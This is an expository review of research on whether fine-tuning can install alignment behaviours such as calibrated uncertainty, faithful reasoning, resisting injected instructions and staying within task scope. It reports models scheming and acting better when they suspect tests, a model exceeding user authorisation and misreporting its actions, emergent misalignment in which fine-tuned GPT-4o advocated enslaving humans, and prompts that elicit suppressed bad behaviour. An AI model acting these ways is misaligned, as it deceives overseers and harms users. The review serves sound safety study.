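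It is less clear whether DPO drew out an ability or built one. The researchers found no trace of the injection-detecting circuit in base models, so post-training must have made at least some of the connections. But one pass through 5,000 pairs seems like very little training to build such a circuit from nothing, and the components it connects may well come from pretraining. Post-training can also hide the ability. When the researchers removed the direction responsible for refusals from the post-trained Gemma model, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

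Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, got a similar increase from a prompt alone. Their 32-billion-weight Qwen model normally denied that a concept had been injected, although its middle layers showed signs of detection that faded towards the final layers. When the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while its false alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The weights hadn't changed, so the model must already have been able to detect injections when it was denying them.

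These results count against the idea that language models have no access to facts about themselves. But noticing an injected "bread" is far simpler than what the pharmacists need. They need the assistant to recognise that leaving last week's wrong dose out of its summary would prevent them from correcting it.

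## Which alignment behaviours has fine-tuning installed, and which has it not?

The pharmacy assistant needs several simpler kinds of honesty to report a mistake that nobody has noticed. It has to judge how likely its advice is to be wrong, tell the truth when people would rather hear something else, and describe accurately what it did. Researchers have tried to train models to do each of these things, to ignore instructions that appear inside documents, and to stay within the limits of a task. Some of these attempts clearly succeeded, but one produced a model that OpenAI decided not to release.

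### Saying how sure it is

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its own answers to arithmetic questions. They wanted it to be calibrated, so that when it said it was 90% sure, it would be right 90% of the time. They measured how often GPT-3 was right on each type of addition and subtraction question, then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples. Each example contained a question, GPT-3's own answer and, as the confidence to state, its success rate on that type of question.

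They then tested the model on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. The score for each answer was

(p − r)²,

where p is the stated confidence and r is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is 90% sure of a wrong answer scores 0.81. The table gives average scores multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

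| Source of the confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model's statement | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Probability the original GPT-3 gave its answer | 37.4 | 10.4 |
| The same confidence every time | 34.1 | 15.3 |

The bottom row shows the score from always giving the same confidence level, chosen because it scored best on the training questions. The fine-tuned model did much better than this on questions with several right answers, where it had to raise its confidence because GPT-3 was right far more often than on the training questions. Its score of 22.0 there is still only modestly better than the 25 that a model would get on any set of questions by always saying 50%. On multiplication and division, the fine-tuned model did no better than the bottom row.

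Lin and colleagues found tentative evidence that GPT-3 was using features from pretraining. GPT-3 became almost as well calibrated from 50 examples in the prompt as it did from fine-tuning. It also learned to express its confidence slightly better with arbitrary names, such as "john" and "sam", than with words like "low" and "high". It seems to have learned to attach the researchers' labels to an estimate it could already make.

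The training data explain some of the remaining errors. The fine-tuned model apparently stated only percentages that had appeared in its examples, and it was underconfident on the easier questions. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) had less success with everyday phrases. GPT-3 learned to hedge fairly sensibly, and was right 74% of the time when it hedged and 83% when it didn't. But when the researchers taught it phrases that express certainty, it was right 79% of the time whether or not it used them, so the phrases were no guide to its accuracy.

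Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, had better results with a wider range of questions. They collected answers from six Llama-2 and Mistral models to about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets, marked each answer right or wrong, and trained a rank-8 LoRA to predict the marks. On an exam covering 57 subjects, with answers in the model's own words, this worked much better than asking the original models how confident they were. Training on 1,000 marked answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000.

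The models' confidence estimates remained reliable on social science questions, although the training data contained almost none. They also carried over between multiple-choice questions and written answers. The models gave lower confidence estimates for questions with no known answer.

The 1,000 marks of right or wrong carry at most one bit each. That is far too little information to teach a model which answers are right in 57 subjects, so most of what the models used must have come from pretraining. A classifier trained on the models' frozen final-layer features did noticeably worse than LoRA, especially on written answers, but as with retraining only the output layer, this is weak evidence that the rest of the model lacked anything.

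Kapoor and colleagues also checked what the LoRA had learned. They replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original marks, so the model could learn only which questions tended to be hard. This worked about as well as the frozen features but much worse than normal training, so normal training must also have taught the models to assess the answers.

The models didn't need special knowledge of themselves to do this. Mistral 7B learned to predict Llama-2-7B's mistakes better than Llama-2-7B did. A general ability to judge answers seems to be enough for this version of "knowing what you don't know", even though it sounds like one of the reflective concepts that Yudkowsky expects to differ in an AI.

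Overly large updates also hurt calibration. When the researchers penalised the LoRA for moving the model's predictions away from the original ones, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 29.9% to 10.8%. The evidence therefore favours narrow data and overly large updates as explanations of poor calibration, and gives little support to the idea that the model lacked the concept it needed.

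Kapoor and colleagues used one copy of each model to answer questions and another to estimate confidence in the answers. They had not yet trained one assistant to do both and to mention its doubts without being asked, for example by telling a customer that its advice about a medicine might be wrong.

### An automated search for fixes

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to look for ways to reduce ten alignment failures. These included lying under pressure, helping with harmful requests, answering confidently without knowing, and sycophancy, here meaning giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on an open model with 2 to 7 billion weights, and shared the results.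 The researchers didn't let the agents copy answers from a stronger model.

For each of three to five tests, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one the training had closed:

c = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

They combined the tests with a geometric mean,

(c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n),

which punishes uneven improvement. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third gets 40%, whereas an ordinary average would give it about 57%.

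The agents made progress on all ten failures. The best method for each also beat the original model on a further test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in almost all cases to longer conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour. But the improvements varied a great deal in size, so fine-tuning can reduce a failure without reliably installing the behaviour that should replace it. The best method against lying closed 82% of the gap, while two runs against sycophancy closed only 23% and 29%.

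The lying experiment used Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The model could name Canberra as the capital of Australia but might still accept a passage that gave the capital as Sydney. The method that worked best collected the model's answers to neutral questions and trained it to give the same answers when a user pressed for a different one. It also used pairs of passages that differed only in whether one statement was true. The model had to correct the false version and continue normally from the true one.

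Without the true statements, the model could have learned to object to everything. The lists behind the pairs contained only 50 facts, so the model could have memorised them. But it improved on an unseen test, which suggests it learned something more general.

About 74% of the methods the agents proposed trained the model on its own responses. When this works, it is good evidence that the model already had what it needed, because it could produce the right answer in one situation and only had to learn to give it in another. Larger training sets didn't produce better scores, so a shortage of data was probably not the main problem. Variety in the tests did matter, since the results didn't generalise when the agents tried to improve the score on only one test.

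However, Chen and colleagues used a test only if the target model's original score was above 5%, because a score near zero might mean that the model lacked a capability. This was sensible for a study of alignment, but it excluded the cases that would have been most informative about what fine-tuning can do without material from pretraining. Every target model already behaved well at least occasionally, so success on all ten failures doesn't show whether fine-tuning can install a behaviour that a model never produces.

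Alongside these improvements, scores on a test of following precise instructions fell for all ten methods. The drop was 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them, including those against lying and against following instructions hidden in documents. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged a general ability, but this test had only 200 questions, so they could detect only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. Some of the models may have become better at resisting pressure partly by paying less attention to what people asked for.

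In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 looked for training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples, it raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already had some supervised training on alignment, so the small number of examples doesn't show how many a base model would need. Sonnet 5 also chose the data using the same kind of automated conversation that produced the final score, which makes that score a little too high.

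All this work depends on tests that can distinguish right behaviour from wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that, in work that is hard for people to check, automated research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. A test for lying about capital cities is easy to mark, but testing whether a weekly summary for pharmacists leaves out the right things is harder, because someone has to decide what the pharmacists needed to know.

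### Scheming and recognising tests

A test can also mislead researchers when the model detects that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, described an attempt to train OpenAI's reasoning models not to scheme (secretly pursue aims that their developers would reject). They trained the models to consider written principles against covert actions before acting.

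Covert actions became much less common in the researchers' tests but didn't disappear. The models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving better when they think they are being watched. It is unclear whether the training changed how the models behave when they don't suspect a test, but nothing in these results suggests that they lacked a concept of covert action.

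In their experiments on larger models and on Claude, Chen and colleagues tried to limit this problem by rejecting any method that made a model more likely to notice it was in a test or to refuse harmless requests. This prevents training from making the problem worse, but it can't remove whatever awareness of being tested the model already had.

### Giving the real reasons for an answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. For example, an assistant might recommend a brand of painkiller because the customer mentioned it, but write only about price in its reasoning. That reasoning would be misleading even if every sentence in it were true.

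*On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ley, Tanneru and colleagues, 2024) measures faithfulness by giving a model longer and longer parts of its own reasoning and checking how probable its final answer becomes. The reasoning is probably influencing the answer if this probability rises as the reasoning goes on, and probably isn't if the model is already certain before the first step. The score is the area above the curve of these probabilities, which is 0 for a model that is certain from the start and 0.5 for one whose probability rises steadily from 0 to 1.

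They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on several kinds of examples. The table gives the model's faithfulness scores on algebra problems, logic problems and TruthfulQA, the test of factual accuracy. The margins of error are about 0.02 to 0.03.

| Training examples | Algebra | Logic | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Correct answers without reasoning | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| The model's own reasoning, unselected | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
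| Its most faithful reasoning | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Its most faithful reasoning, chosen from ten attempts per question | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.35 |

Ley and colleagues concluded that the improvements from fine-tuning were marginal and didn't generalise. Training made no clear difference in algebra. It helped with logic problems, but using only the most faithful reasoning was hardly better than using all of it. On TruthfulQA, training on correct answers without any reasoning did as well as training on the most carefully selected reasoning. Fine-tuning could make Llama-3-8B more faithful on TruthfulQA, but accuracy fell by about 20%.

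The training probably failed because its examples couldn't single out faithful reasoning. Whether reasoning is faithful depends on how the model reached its answer, which the text alone doesn't show. The same paragraph about the price of painkillers could be faithful from one model and unfaithful from another, but supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rewards a model for reproducing it in either case.

The measure is also flawed because it gives a low score to a model that can answer without reasoning, however honest the model's explanation is. Ley and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more accurate than the other models but less faithful, and they note that on TruthfulQA it answered just as well without any reasoning. It may have scored low partly because the questions were easy for it.

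They also trained probes to predict from Llama-3-8B's activations whether its reasoning would score above the median for faithfulness. Some attention heads predicted this better than others, which suggests that the model had some relevant information. But changing the activations of those heads didn't improve faithfulness much. These results don't establish whether the model had a concept of faithfulness, or whether it could use one to control its explanations.

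More recent work has made faster progress by rewarding models for reasoning that correctly predicts their behaviour. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a second model reads the reasoning and predicts the first model's answer to a changed version of the question. Suppose a customer mentions a brand, and the assistant claims to have chosen a painkiller for its price. The second model would predict the same recommendation if the customer had not mentioned the brand. If the recommendation changes, the prediction is wrong and the assistant loses the reward.

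The researchers applied this to models with up to 235 billion weights. When the test question contained a misleading hint, it raised a monitor's accuracy by 35 percentage points. With more general changes to the question, predictions improved by only 2 points. The training also did not generalise from hints that push a model towards an answer to hints that push it away from one.

The models learned to reveal one kind of influence on their answers quite well, so that pattern is hard to explain by saying they lack any concept of such an influence. They may have learned something narrower, such as mentioning anything in the question that recommends an answer. Training on both kinds of hints would help show whether the data were the problem.

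*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that using reinforcement learning (RL) to reward correct answers often made the reasoning of models that work with images less faithful. The researchers then rewarded a model only when its answer was correct and its reasoning was consistent with that answer, but the model learned shortcuts instead. They concluded that this kind of reward can't produce both robustness and faithfulness unless the base model can already distinguish valid signals from invalid ones.

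A model may fail to reason faithfully because it never learned to tell valid signals from invalid ones. But a model that has this skill can also take a shortcut, because the shortcut earns the reward more often. We can't tell which explanation is correct from the failure alone. A more convincing test would use the same reward to train two models that differ only in whether they have learned the distinction. Nobody seems to have shown in this way that a missing concept prevents faithful reasoning.

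### Keeping instructions apart from data

Suppose a pharmacist asks the assistant to translate an email that ends "Please reply with your opening hours." The assistant should translate this sentence rather than answer it, because the pharmacist's request is an instruction and the email is data to process. A model that confuses the two may obey instructions that a stranger has put in a document.

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) points out that the architecture of current language models does not formally separate instructions from data. Both reach the model as tokens in the same sequence. Developers can mark where a document begins and ends, but the model has to learn to treat the text between the marks as data, even when it looks exactly like a request from the user.

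*ASIDE* (2025) changes the model itself. A language model begins by turning each token t into a list of numbers e(t), called an embedding. ASIDE uses this list if the token belongs to an instruction, and a rotated version if it belongs to data:

instruction: e(t),  data: R·e(t),

where R is a rotation. Rotating the lists preserves their lengths and the angles between them, so the words in a document keep their relationships to one another. But the word "reply" in the pharmacist's request now enters the model as a different list from the word "reply" in the email.

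The researchers could modify existing models to mark each token clearly as instruction or data, without repeating pretraining. After training on ordinary instructions and responses, with no special safety examples, the modified models were better at separating instructions from data. Marking every token apparently made the distinction easier for the models to use.

This is a slightly different problem from a missing concept. A model can understand that an email is something to translate, yet lose track of which words came from the email. *ASIDE* suggests that ordinary models had little clear signal of which words were data, but it doesn't show that they have no concept of data. If they had needed to learn that concept from scratch, training on ordinary instructions would probably have been less effective.

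Ordinary training can also reduce a model's tendency to follow instructions hidden in data, without a change to its architecture. Following such instructions was one of the ten failures in Chen and colleagues' study, and the agents reduced it in a 2-billion-weight Qwen model. The best method also improved the model's score on an unseen test that required using software tools, but it was one of the five methods that reduced instruction-following by about ten points. A model that can't easily tell where an instruction came from may learn to obey fewer instructions in general, including legitimate ones.

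The better-supported explanation for why fine-tuning fails here is that the model struggles to apply the concept to each part of the input, and that training examples alone are an inefficient way to make the boundary clear. Nobody appears to have shown that it fails because the concept is missing.

### Staying within the scope of a task

The most prominent recent failure is in getting a model to stop and ask. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 after internal tests. The model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and in some tests it did not accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and how it reported its work.

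These are very close to the behaviours the pharmacists need. If an assistant changes a customer's prescription record without permission and then leaves the change out of its summary, both decisions keep people from correcting it.

The press reports give no rates, so it is hard to tell how badly the training failed. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report didn't name. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra itself more likely than earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

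A missing concept seems an unlikely explanation of the decline, because it would be strange for a newer and more capable model to understand less about permission than its predecessor. Jain's description of the development process suggests another cause. Mint reports that the new model was less "lazy" when tasks became difficult, and that OpenAI faced a choice between making it persistent and keeping it from doing unsafe or unauthorised things.

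Suppose RL rewards a model only for completing a task. If one attempt stops to ask for permission and another goes ahead and finishes, the second gets the reward and becomes more likely. The model can understand permission throughout training and still learn to disregard it. However, this is only a plausible account. Without details of GPT-6.1 Astra's training, outsiders can't tell whether its persistence caused the problem, or how much data about staying in scope it had seen.

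There is also no published evidence that the model lacked the concept. OpenAI could test this by showing it records of other agents' work and asking which actions went beyond the user's instructions. If it identified them reliably but did the same things itself, the problem would be in how it chooses its actions. If it failed to identify even obvious cases, a missing or badly formed concept would be more likely.

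### The cases side by side

Fine-tuning has worked best where a model could already give the right answer in some situation, and researchers could train on that answer or grade it accurately. It is much harder to write down the right response when it depends on the model's real reasons or on what a user would have authorised. This difference explains the uneven results at least as well as concepts missing from pretraining would, and nobody has shown that a concept was missing in any of these cases.

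| Behaviour | Result of training | How far it generalised | Best-supported explanation of the remaining failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating uncertainty | Reliable estimates from about 1,000 marked answers | New subjects and question formats | Narrow data, or too large a change to the model |
| Telling the truth under pressure | Closed 82% of the gap to a perfect score | An unseen test and a model 4.5 times as large | Data that also fit simpler rules |
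| Resisting users' mistaken beliefs | Closed 23% and 29% of the gap in two runs | An unseen test and a larger model | Unclear |
| Avoiding covert actions | Much less common, but still present | Uncertain, because models often recognise tests | Unintended generalisation is possible |
| Giving the real reasons for an answer | Marginal gains in 2024; a monitor 35 points more accurate in 2026 | Not to hints that dissuade | Examples and rewards that don't single out faithful reasoning |
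| Keeping instructions apart from data | Better with separate embeddings, and with ordinary training at some cost | An unseen test with software tools, for ordinary training | No clear signal of where each token came from |
| Staying within scope | GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of OpenAI's standard | Unpublished | Possibly rewards for finishing tasks |

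## Why can a behaviour be within reach and still not hold?

A model can have every concept a behaviour needs and still not show the behaviour reliably. Training may strengthen a different concept that fits the examples equally well, or it may produce the right behaviour in a form that further training soon removes.

### Training on insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that had a security flaw. The model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and argued for enslaving humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that in the researchers' controls, the effect did not appear when the code was secure or when the examples presented insecure code as educational. The educational code also had flaws, so the flaws alone can't explain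 the change. The main difference was what the examples implied about the assistant's motives.

The original examples fit the rule "write insecure code", but they also fit "try to harm the user", and both rules give a low loss. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied why training favours the broader rule. They first showed that the effect isn't limited to code by fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while correct answers did not. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. A version of GPT-4o without safety training also became misaligned, so the cause can't simply be that fine-tuning erased the model's refusals.

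The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text and looked for features that became more active after the bad fine-tuning. They found ten features, out of 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled misalignment. In ordinary text, the strongest one responds to the speech of morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed their misalignment.

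Wang and colleagues' explanation resembles the persona selection model. A malicious character would write insecure code, so strengthening that character lowers the loss on all 6,000 examples, but it also brings out the character's other habits. Reinforcement learning (RL) that rewarded wrong answers also produced broad misalignment, although a reward carries very little information. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

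*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, between 17% and 35% of the models' answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after fine-tuning on good advice. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B, without the bad fine-tuning, made 62% of its answers misaligned. But only a fifth of the selected features could cause misalignment, and those that had grown most in fine-tuning were not the most effective at causing it.

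They also searched a million web pages for text that activated these features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same content did. Training on stories about villains therefore seems much less harmful than training on answers a villain would give, though the style of the model-written pairs may also have mattered.

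Emergent misalignment can disappear as quickly as it appears. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 35 training steps on secure code reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%, and 35 steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice then wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Training on health advice had suppressed the malicious character without fully removing the habit of writing insecure code, which had first brought that character out.

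### Why a narrow change spreads

A small example shows how training can spread a change that the data never required. Suppose a model's tendency to give harmful answers is

f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

where x₁ is 1 whenever the assistant is speaking and x₂ is 1 only when the request is about code. Both weights start at zero, and the training examples require f to be 1 on requests about code. Any weights that add up to 1 will do. Setting w₂ to 1 and leaving w₁ alone would confine the change to code, but gradient descent, the usual training method, moves each weight in proportion to its feature. It ends with both weights at 0.5, so f also rises to 0.5 on requests that have nothing to do with code.

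If pretraining had made the code feature three times as strong, with x₂ = 3, training would end at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3, and f would rise by only 0.1 elsewhere. How far the change spreads therefore depends on the strength of the pretrained features as well as on the data. Adding an example of a harmless answer to an ordinary request could still prevent the spread, because it would require w₁ to be zero and leave only the narrow solution.

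Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove a general version of this result. They call unintended change on other inputs "spillover", and show that

average squared change elsewhere ≥ c × (γr/σ)².

Here r is the size of the change the examples require, σ is the most that the model's outputs on those examples can change when the weights move by one unit, and c is a constant. The overlap γ is the least that outputs elsewhere can change when the weights move by one unit in a direction the examples can push them. In the small example, r is 1, σ is √2 and γ is 1/√2. With c equal to 1, the formula gives 0.5², exactly the spillover calculated above.

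Keeping the update small doesn't remove this problem, because the weights have to move some minimum distance to fit the examples. In tests on small networks, Awasthi and colleagues penalised large changes to the weights. The weights moved less, but spillover remained high wherever the overlap was high. Outputs sometimes changed more for inputs that looked less like the training examples than for inputs that looked more like them.

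The proof assumes squared error, which is not the usual loss for language models, and far fewer examples than weights. It also assumes that the model's gradients barely change during training, much as Malladi and colleagues' kernel account does. Adding examples tends to lower γ, because γ is a minimum over all the directions the examples can push in, so the bound may be very weak for 6,000 examples. Awasthi and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation still needs testing in real language models. Even if it holds there, it explains only why other answers change. To explain why they become malicious, we still need something like the persona feature.

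### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Selection can also go wrong within a single response. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call safety training shallow if it changes the base model's probabilities mainly for the first few tokens of a response. They found that making an unaligned model more likely to begin with a refusal was enough to make it about as safe as an aligned one in ordinary tests. Training can therefore lower the loss a great deal by changing only how responses begin. If a response starts some other way, the model may continue it much as the base model would.

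Ordinary refusal training data make this likely. Each example begins with a refusal, so the model is never trained to stop after a bad start. RL may not help much either. If a model already refuses with its first word 99% of the time, only 1% of its attempts will begin badly, so RL will rarely train it to recover.

Such a model has evidently learned to recognise harm, not just to say "sorry", but this recognition has too little influence on what it writes next. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models' internal signs of recognising harm become clearer as a harmful response goes on, and that these signs are easiest to read at the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn.

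*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. It trains a model to write an assessment of the request and a decision before it responds. This training changed the model's probabilities throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision, instead of mainly in the opening words. A similar remedy for the pharmacy assistant might be to train it on conversations in which it starts to recommend ibuprofen, remembers the blood thinners and corrects itself.

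### Drifting back after alignment

A behaviour that holds throughout a response may still not survive later training. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this elasticity: pretrained models tend to keep their original distribution of responses, and models that have moved further from it return faster when training reverses. They attribute this largely to pretraining using far more data than alignment does.

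*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises experiments in which models trained on a larger number of aligned examples did better at first but got worse faster when researchers fine-tuned them on bad ones. The effect was stronger in larger models, whose performance fell quickly and then levelled off. If this holds for the largest models, greater size alone won't make alignment more durable.

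Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a more detailed account. They follow the probability p that a model gives an aligned response, and split its change during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) into two parts. The "driving force" comes from the new training data, and the "rebound force" comes from the model's current responses. In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound force is

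−p Σaᵢ² + (1 − p) Σbᵢ²,

where aᵢ is the probability of token i when the response is aligned and bᵢ is its probability when it isn't. A sum of squares is high when the model nearly always uses the same words. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 90% of the time, always with the same first word, and its harmful responses have ten equally likely first words. The rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If the refusals also had ten equally likely first words, it would be only −0.08.

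If the new data contain exactly the mixture of responses that the model already gives, the driving force is +0.89 and cancels the rebound force, so the rebound force is not a memory of pretraining, despite its name. The behaviour starts to weaken when the new data no longer support it, as when a customer fine-tunes an assistant on sales transcripts that contain no refusals.

Huang and colleagues tested these predictions on base models with 2 to 8 billion weights. They trained the models to refuse harmful requests, then trained them on unsafe responses. The models' safety quickly fell back to its starting level, no matter how long the first stage had lasted. Models that had learned from more varied refusals became safer and lost their safety more slowly, even when the second stage used ordinary instructions. Misaligned models were just as unstable and returned to normal after a few steps on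 good data.

In a third stage, the researchers repeated the original training. Models that had trained longer the first time relearned the behaviour faster, even though the researchers had matched their scores before this stage began. The first training had therefore had a lasting effect that the scores didn't show. Similarly, a model that no longer seemed misaligned could become misaligned again after a few steps of bad training. The theory covers only SFT with limited data, and the researchers couldn't measure the two forces directly in models of this size.

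### How harmless training can damage safety

Later training can weaken safety even when the new task has nothing to do with it. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain how this could happen even if the first updates hardly affect safety. Let a be progress on a harmless task and b be movement of the weights in a direction that damages safety. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is

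L = −a − kab.

At the start, a and b are both zero, so the loss has no slope in b and the first step leaves safety alone. But as a grows, increasing b also starts to lower the loss. If a grows roughly in step with the training time t, then b grows at a rate of kt and reaches about kt²/2. If the damage to safety is λb²/2, it comes to

λk²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the damage by 16, and tripling it by 81. A developer who checked the model early in training might see almost no damage and wrongly expect the same later.

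Springer and colleagues prove a similar fourth-power lower bound for the early part of training, under three conditions. Safety must depend strongly on a few directions in the weights and only weakly on the rest. The first updates must be almost perpendicular to those directions. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss must then bend later updates towards them, as the term kab does here. For simplicity, the main proof also assumes that the model starts out perfectly aligned, but they extend the results to weaker assumptions.

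They call the damage "structurally inevitable", but this is true only when all three conditions hold. They found good evidence for the first in real models. The third is the crucial one, and they say that calculating this curvature for large models still takes too much computation. Their main experiments instead measured how far fine-tuning moved two small models in the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, this score separated most of the more damaging datasets from the benign ones, but with LoRA it didn't clearly separate them. The fourth-power law is therefore a plausible explanation for sudden losses of safety, but it hasn't been established as a rate for fine-tuning in general.

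### Behaviours that some prompt can bring out

Fine-tuning may also leave an unwanted behaviour in place and only make it rare. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, some prompt can then bring it out. They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ produces badly behaved text, P₊ produces well-behaved text and α is the initial weight of the bad part. They give every sentence a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). A prompt changes the weights, because text that is more probable under P₋ is evidence for P₋. If each sentence of such text adds at least β to the expected log of the ratio between the two probabilities, a prompt of

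(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences is enough to bring the model's average score within ε of the bad part's level, or below it.

The required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so making a behaviour much rarer gives little protection. With β = 2 and ε = 0.1, a behaviour with an initial weight of one in a million needs a prompt of about 9 sentences, and one with a weight of one in a trillion needs about 16. Choosing the best of n responses adds only (log n)/β sentences to the prompt.

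This framework, which Wolf and colleagues call behaviour expectation bounds, depends on two strong assumptions. P₋ must behave badly on average after every possible prompt, and its text must remain distinguishable from P₊'s however long it gets. A hostile character might meet both conditions. But suppose the pharmacy assistant gives a wrong dose once in 10,000 answers because of a random arithmetic slip. The text before a slip looks like any other text, so there may be no prompt that makes slips more likely, and the theorem doesn't apply. The fact that a behaviour still has some probability therefore doesn't guarantee that a prompt can elicit it.

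The theorem also covers only the next sentence a model produces after the prompt, and it assumes that nobody adjusts the model's weights or activations. It doesn't cover systems that limit prompt length or block bad outputs with a separate filter. It guarantees that a suitable prompt exists, but not that anyone can find it. The proof draws the prompt from P₋, which nobody can isolate in a real model. But when Wolf and colleagues used a fine-tuned model as a stand-in for P₋, a few sentences were enough to make a chat version of Llama 2 behave badly.

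They also estimated that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the pretrained one. They conjecture that post-training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier for a prompt to single out. Either way, the model has learned both the good behaviour and the bad one, so missing material can't explain the failure. The result may matter little for a pharmacy whose customers aren't trying to provoke the assistant, but it is a good reason not to rely on fine-tuning alone for a system that attackers can question all day.

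### How these failures differ from missing material

Training tends to work quickly when a model already has what a behaviour needs, so the speed of learning is a useful clue. Problems tend to appear afterwards, when the behaviour fails to transfer or soon disappears. Emergent misalignment took 6,000 examples to produce and 35 steps to suppress. Huang and colleagues' models quickly lost their refusals but relearned them faster than they had first learned them.

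When a model did not learn what a behaviour requires in pretraining, it more often learns that behaviour slowly throughout fine-tuning. This happened with O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, Qu's models that lacked one of the two operations, and the story model trained without any plot twists.

Neither pattern is proof. We would also expect fast learning with poor transfer if the concept were missing and the model had memorised the examples or learned an easier substitute. Slow learning may come from a low learning rate or a LoRA that is too small.

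The effect of a small change to the data is often more informative. Suppose the pharmacy assistant learns to report its mistakes only when a pharmacist asks about them. If, after training on 50 examples of unprompted reports, it also volunteers kinds of mistake that the examples didn't cover, it almost certainly had the concept already, and the first dataset had failed to single that concept out. If it volunteers only the kinds of mistake in those 50 examples, and each new kind needs its own set, it becomes more likely that the assistant lacks the concept.

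## How can one tell in advance whether fine-tuning will work, and what helps when it will not?

Training an assistant on 50 extra examples can help show whether it lacks a concept, but a developer must first collect the data and pay for the training. Qu proposes measurements a developer can make beforehand to help choose a remedy.

### Testing the parts and the whole

The developer first breaks the behaviour into primitives, the simple skills that make it up. This breakdown can come from human experts, a stronger model or a program that generates solutions, but not from the model that training will produce.

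The next step is to test each primitive alone. Each test gives the model the result of any earlier steps and tells it exactly what to do next, so it has nothing to plan. If q_j is the model's success rate on primitive j, its primitive coverage is

coverage = min(q₁, q₂, …, q_m).

Qu uses the lowest success rate because one unreliable skill can spoil the whole behaviour. But one badly designed test can distort that minimum, so Qu recommends reporting the overall success rates too.

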